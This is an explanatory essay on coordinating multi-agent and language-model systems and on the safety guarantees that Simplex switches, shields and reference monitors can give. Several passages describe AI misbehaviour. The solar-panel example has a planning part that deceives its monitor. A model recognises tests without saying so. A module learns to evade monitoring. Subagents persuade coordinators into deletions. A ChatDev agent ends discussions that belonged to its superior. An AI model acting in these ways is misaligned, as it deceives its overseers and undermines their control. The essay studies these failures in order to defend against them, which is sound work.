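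Pitre and colleagues also compared designs on the same questions. Giving the team a hierarchy, which acted as a selector, reduced switching between answers (something like dithering) but not the overall failure rate. Increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and the larger team more often failed to adopt correct answers held by a minority. But letting agents look up evidence cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

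Teams of language models without a coordinator have trouble deferring to their best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four models discuss problems for four rounds and then vote. On five standard benchmarks, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member in relative terms. If the best member scored 80%, the team would score between 47% and 75%. Telling a team who the expert was didn't close the gap, because its members tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's.

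This tendency to compromise is almost the opposite of capture. It also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage. Like the limited weights in DAMN's steering votes, it restricts how much any one module can harm or help.

Sometimes an agent makes a decision that belongs to another. ChatDev, one of the systems Cemri and colleagues studied, imitates a software company. Its chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with every requirement. This is a small case of bypass, because the junior agent didn't need its superior's consent. The researchers changed the rules so that only the senior agent could end a discussion. Changes to ChatDev's roles and structure improved its results by up to 15.6 percentage points but didn't make it reliable.

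### Loops and deadlocks

An agent normally works in a loop of reasoning, using a tool and reading the result. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains that the loop can run forever unless a limit covers the whole path back to its start. Common frameworks can limit the number of turns, but that limit may not cover the whole loop. Suppose each of two agents may take ten turns before it must finish or hand over the task. If every handover resets the count, they can pass the task back and forth forever without either exceeding its limit.

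Such a loop is a stall, but agents can also deadlock by waiting for one another. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with a classic puzzle. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left forks at once, none of them can eat.

When all the agents acted at once, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in 13% of trials. These rates somewhat overstate the problem, because a trial counted as a deadlock as soon as each agent held one fork, even though an agent could still have put its fork down. Trials also counted as deadlocks if time ran out before every agent had eaten enough.

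Changing the rules greatly reduced deadlocks with the same model. One round of messages barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still deadlocked in 87% of trials, but three rounds brought the rate down to zero. Telling odd-numbered agents to pick up the left fork first and even-numbered agents the right, which breaks the circular wait, also brought it to zero. With only 20 trials for each change, the true deadlock rate after either one could still be as high as 16%.

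A simple selector that lets one agent act at a time prevented deadlock for three of the five models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of trials and Grok 4.1 in 25%. Claude often waited when the selector gave it a turn, so the group ran out of time.

### Reports that read like instructions

A faulty module in DAMN could send a wrong number but nothing else. A coordinator built from a language model reads its subagents' reports as text, in the same stream as its own instructions. Nothing in the text itself forces the model to treat one sentence as an order and another as information.

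Suppose a subagent reviews a company's files and reports, "The old records are no longer needed and should be deleted." The subagent may mean this as a suggestion for the company's managers, but the coordinator may treat it as a command and assign another agent to delete the records. This can happen even if nobody intended to deceive anyone.

A limit on numbers can't prevent this form of capture, because the report can change the coordinator's goal as well as how it rates the options. A designer can reduce the risk by accepting only fixed fields, such as a date or a choice between "found" and "not found". But a coordinator that receives only a date can't tell whether the subagent guessed it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coordinators acted on a risky subagent's response in 72% of cases where another subagent had contradicted it. This is much clearer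 evidence of capture than the book and song mix-up.

A subagent's tools determine whether it can bypass the coordinator. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, subagents could only search and report, so a mistake could reach the user only through the coordinator's answer. A subagent that can send emails or delete files may act before the coordinator receives its report, so even a coordinator that reads every report correctly would learn of the mistake too late to prevent it. Engineers can look for this risk in the list of permissions before the agents start work, but they have to test the coordinator to find out how it responds to a misleading report.

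## When can a safety guarantee rest on a coordinator?

Engineers can prove that some machines will stay safe even while an unverified controller is in charge. They do this with the *Simplex architecture*, which has two controllers and a switch. The advanced controller does the work and may contain bugs, or a neural network that no one fully understands. The baseline controller can do little except keep the machine safe, but engineers have verified that it does. They have also verified that the switch hands over to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. *S3A* (2012) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics among its uses.

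### Handing over in time

The guarantee depends on the switch acting while the machine is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the baseline controller can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but its state isn't recoverable because it can't brake in time.

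Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. The baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s², and a handover takes half a second, during which the car keeps its speed. To stop in time, the car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

If the switch checks the distance ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the switch should act at 52 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this as a common technique, in which engineers shrink the set of recoverable states by the maximum possible change in state over one time step.

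The next table shows what happens if the switch acts at 50 metres but one of the assumptions is wrong.

| What is different | Distance needed | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 m | 0 |
| The advanced controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the handover is complete | 57 m | 8 m/s |
| The handover takes a full second | 60 m | 10 m/s |
| A wet road halves the braking | 90 m | 14 m/s |

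The acceleration case matters because the switch is supposed to work whatever the advanced controller does. Engineers have to allow for the worst command that controller could give before the switch takes control from it, or separately limit the acceleration it can command.

A Simplex switch can also hand control back to the advanced controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable. The braking car has to wait until it has stopped or the obstacle has moved. If the advanced controller took over earlier, a second handover would take another half second, and the car no longer has enough room for that delay.

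*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its baseline controller carries out one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. Engineers disagree about how much they need to know about a baseline controller. Some verify it very thoroughly, along with the monitor and the switch, while others make no assumptions about it.

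*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed how checks during operation can replace advance verification of the baseline controller. In the car, for example, the baseline controller could supply a complete plan for stopping after each proposed move. The switch would allow the move only if that plan still worked afterwards, and would otherwise carry out the last plan that passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues proved the architecture safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The switch still needs an accurate model of the machine, including how well the brakes work, to check a stopping plan.

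### Shields for learning agents

An agent that learns by trial and error may have to try a dangerous action to find out that it's dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a *shield*, a program that stops the learner from carrying out unsafe actions. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. An algorithm then builds the shield from the rule and a simplified model of the environment.

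Suppose a cleaning robot uses one unit of battery per step, whether it moves or waits, and must never run out of power while away from its dock. The shield has to ensure that the robot always has at least as many units left as steps to the dock. With seven units left and six steps to go, the robot may move towards the dock or wait. The shield blocks a move away from the dock, which would leave six units for seven steps. If the robot waits, it has six units for six steps and must then head for the dock.

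The learner can choose freely among the actions the shield allows. In every scenario tested, agents with a shield performed at least as well as agents without one. In most cases the shield also improved learning, probably because the learner spent less time on actions that end badly.

The shield doesn't use the learner's Q-values, so inflating them can't change which actions it blocks. But the shield would fail if the battery gauge read too high, or if a thick carpet made each step use two units of charge. The researchers consider the method's main drawback to be its need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

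A shield or a Simplex switch only has to exclude unacceptable actions, so the impossibility results about ranking actions don't rule out a safety guarantee. However, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the agent does anything useful; for example, a robot that never leaves its dock still satisfies the battery rule.

### Three requirements from computer security, and a fourth

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a *reference monitor* that would make this possible. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

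- The system must always consult it.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the system always consults the monitor, programs can't bypass it. Anderson argued that if a system suspends the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, shows how hard it can be to meet all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that protection switched off. The system therefore didn't always consult the monitor. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have solved this problem, but the operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions,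 too many to verify. A coordinator built from a large language model has billions of learned numbers, so it fails the size requirement by a much wider margin.

Testing can't make up for this. Anderson wrote that "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system, had succeeded in every known attempt. Even a failed attempt would show only that this team hadn't found a way in.

The ban on tampering prevents a module from rewriting the selector, but capture happens while the selector is working as designed. A reference monitor resists capture because it grants access from a list that an outside authority has approved, regardless of the needs a program reports. It still has to identify the user each program is working for. Anderson's design assumes reliable identification, protected communications and working hardware. If identification failed, a program mistaken for another user's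 would get that user's permissions.

Simplex has similar requirements. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that its guarantee holds only if the baseline controller and the switch run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can leave the machine unprotected. *S3A* reduces this risk by putting the baseline controller and the switch on a separate chip. Its switch monitors both the physical machine and the computer that runs the advanced controller.

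A monitor could meet all three of Anderson's requirements and still cause a deadlock by refusing every request. That would keep a secret file safe, but a car heading towards an obstacle would hit it if the monitor refused every command to brake or steer. A selector that controls something in motion therefore also needs a safe action that it can start in time without any module's approval. In the braking example, that action is braking, which the switch has to start at least 50 metres from the obstacle. If the switch hasn't received clearance by then, it can brake without waiting for a slow check to finish. Buridan's principle still rules out an absolute guarantee that it will act by the deadline, but engineers can make a failure extremely rare.

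### Two braking systems in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car, a modified Volvo, had a factory-installed automatic emergency braking system. That system was off because the car was designed to disable it whenever Uber's software was driving.

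The Volvo system was switched off for two technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems told it to brake. Switching off the Volvo system removed the conflict but left the car with one fewer way to stop.

When preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², Uber's software waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay in case the danger was a false alarm, and to give the human operator time to take over. If the danger remained, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, without braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

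NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification kept changing, and each change discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software planned to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software found a bicycle directly in the car's path, and the one-second pause began |
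| 0.2 | 40 mph | The pause ended and the alert sounded |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

When the alert sounded, the car was about 4 metres from the woman. Even braking as hard as it could on that road, it would have needed about 18 metres to stop. If we think of the operator as the baseline controller, the handover came long after the last recoverable state.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained when the pause began.

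Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. It avoided a collision in 17 cases and reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Together, the two tests are fairly good evidence that the disabled system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

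The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. As with MCAS, the designers had relied on a person to step in quickly when the automation failed. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation very poorly and detect its failures less reliably when they are rare. A person therefore becomes a worse backup as the advanced controller improves.

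Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms, because unnecessary braking can also cause crashes. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. These figures don't show how many of the test cars had braked unnecessarily.

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and kept the Volvo system on. The two companies agreed on rules for which system has priority when both call for braking. Uber removed the one-second pause and let braking increase four times as quickly. The company told investigators that false alarms hadn't increased, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

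### When the modules have goals of their own

A braking system has no goal that misleading the switch would serve. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses the term *subsystem alignment* for the problem of building an agent whose parts don't work against one another or against the agent as a whole. A designer may create the problem by giving two parts different goals, but it can also arise by accident. If an agent searches through a very large number of programs for one that performs well, it may find one that pursues a goal of its own and may perform well during the search only because doing so serves that goal.

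There are reasons to give an agent's parts different rewards instead of the same goal. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better. But the part that decides whether to practise or look for food should find practice more rewarding when the song sounds worse, because that is when the bird most needs to practise.

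Byrnes applies the same idea to an AI system trying to invent a better solar panel. If one reward trains both its planning and its choice of words, the system may learn to tell people whatever helps the project. Byrnes would give the part that chooses words its own reward, based only on clear and honest communication. The planning part might then try to deceive or interfere with that part, since honest reports could get in the way of its plan.

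Byrnes thinks designers will have to deal with such conflicts anyway, because a system that monitors or retrains an AI is also a part whose goals may differ from the AI's. The riskiest period begins when the AI becomes capable enough to undermine its monitors and ends when people have verified its motives. One precaution is to keep the planning part from learning how the other part works, so that the planner can't easily find ways to manipulate it. This extends Anderson's ban on tampering, since a part may be able to influence a selector it can't rewrite.

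*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, much as the braking car does. Such a guarantee needs three components:

- A *safety specification* states what must not happen. In the braking example, the car must not hit the obstacle.
- A *world model* describes how the system and its surroundings behave, including the car's speed, its brakes and the half-second delay.
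- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, as the calculation of 50 metres did.

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. The world model can leave out much, but it must include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, its assumptions should also be conservative, such as braking of 5 m/s² for brakes that reached 7 m/s² in tests.

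Progress on the three components has been uneven. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making it feasible to verify software on a much larger scale, which helps mainly with the verifier. The neural networks that keep F-16s apart come close to meeting the full definition, because equations describe the movement of aircraft well. Such a guarantee would be much harder to give for an agent that can send emails and run programs, because someone would have to model how people react to an email and define harm precisely enough for a proof. Guaranteed Safe AI is still a research programme for such agents.

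### Can a simple coordinator govern a more capable module?

The argument for a simple coordinator is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but almost anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. Similarly, a small program that checks mathematical proofs can reject every faulty one, even if the system that wrote them is far more capable. If a Simplex switch can calculate whether a car could still stop after accelerating, it can check a neural network's command to accelerate without analyzing why the network produced it.

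Critics of this argument can reply that a coordinator has to understand what it approves, because an action can pass every check and still do harm. Suppose a company's coordinator lets a purchasing agent make any payment below £10,000. Twelve payments of £9,000 would each pass the check and add up to £108,000. A limit on the daily total would prevent this, but the agent might then sign a contract that commits the company to paying later. New rules only close gaps that somebody has thought of, and a more capable agent is better at finding others.

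A simple coordinator can also block everything it can't check. The company could allow payments only to approved suppliers, set a limit on the total and stop the agent from signing contracts. These rules would make losses from payments easy to limit, but the agent could no longer accept a good offer from a new supplier.

The disagreement is about whether people can describe the harm they want to prevent in terms the coordinator can check. They can describe a collision with a stationary obstacle using distance, speed and braking. But checking a business plan would require the coordinator to judge whether the plan was wise, which a short list of rules can't do.

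A coordinator built from a language model could read the contract and judge whether it is a good idea. But people can't fully verify such a coordinator, and a module may be able to persuade it, as risky subagents often did in the experiments by Mao and colleagues.

A company can use a language-model coordinator as the advanced controller and have a small program enforce the payment limits. The coordinator reads reports, makes plans and assigns tasks. If a misleading report leads it to attempt a payment above the limit, the program blocks the payment. The guarantee rests on the program and covers only what the program checks, so the coordinator can still waste money within the limits.

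### Looking inside the modules

A coordinator would need fewer rules if people could find out what a module was trying to do. They can read its reports and written reasoning, but a capable module may leave things out of both. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere increasingly worry that this kind of monitoring will get worse as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

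Researchers can instead examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original activations, the more information about them the description must contain.

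Researchers who used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A module that recognises a test may behave differently in normal use, so a guarantee based on tests may not hold there. Other methods supported the findings. But the tool's training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description can be plausible and still wrong.

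Anthropic already monitors its models using tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. His team has also moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025.

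Even a good monitor can't provide a guarantee by itself. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 harmful actions, misses ten and raises about 10,000 false alarms. This would be a useful reduction in harm if the company could investigate all the alarms. But the 90% detection rate is based on past behaviour, and it could fall sharply if a module learned during training to evade the monitor.

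### What a guarantee has to assume

Anyone who offers a safety guarantee for an agent with a coordinator should state the assumptions it depends on. The table lists the main ones and how well people can check them today.

| Assumption | Example | Can people check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the harm that matters | A payment limit also has to cover contracts | Only partly; reviewers can find gaps but can't show that none remain |
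| The world model is accurate or errs on the side of caution | The brakes achieve at least 5 m/s² | Yes for many machines, within the conditions tested; poorly for people's reactions |
| The selector gets accurate information | The car's distance sensor works | Partly, by comparing sensors that don't share a fault |
| Modules can act only through the selector | A subagent can't send emails itself | Mostly, from wiring and permissions; indirect influence is harder to find |
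| The selector works correctly, runs on time and resists tampering | The switch keeps running if the main computer crashes | Yes for a small program on separate hardware; no for a large language model |
| A safe action is always available in time | The car can stop from every state that the switch allows | Yes if engineers can calculate the outcome; often unclear for business decisions |
| The modules are honest or have good motives | A subagent doesn't hide a failed search | No; tests and monitors provide evidence but no guarantee |

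A safety guarantee can hold even if some modules are dishonest. The braking car's guarantee does, because the switch measures the distance itself and the advanced controller can't override the brakes. The company's payment limit also holds, as long as every payment goes through the small program. But a coordinator that relies on a subagent's word that records are unnecessary when deciding whether to delete them needs that subagent to be honest. The company could remove this assumption by keeping a backup that no module can delete.

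The assumptions can also depend on one another. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) handles this with contracts between components, in which each component guarantees something as long as certain assumptions hold. In the car, the braking component might guarantee a stop within 50 metres if the speed component never exceeds 20 metres a second. If an update raises the top speed to 25, the car needs 75 metres to stop, and the braking guarantee no longer applies even though the braking component hasn't changed.

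A guarantee should therefore also state which changes require a new check. For the car, these include new tyres, a software update that makes it accelerate harder, and a switch that runs on a slower computer. For a team of language-model agents, they include a retrained subagent or a new tool. If the new tool lets a subagent send emails, nobody should rely on the old guarantee until someone has checked the new permissions.
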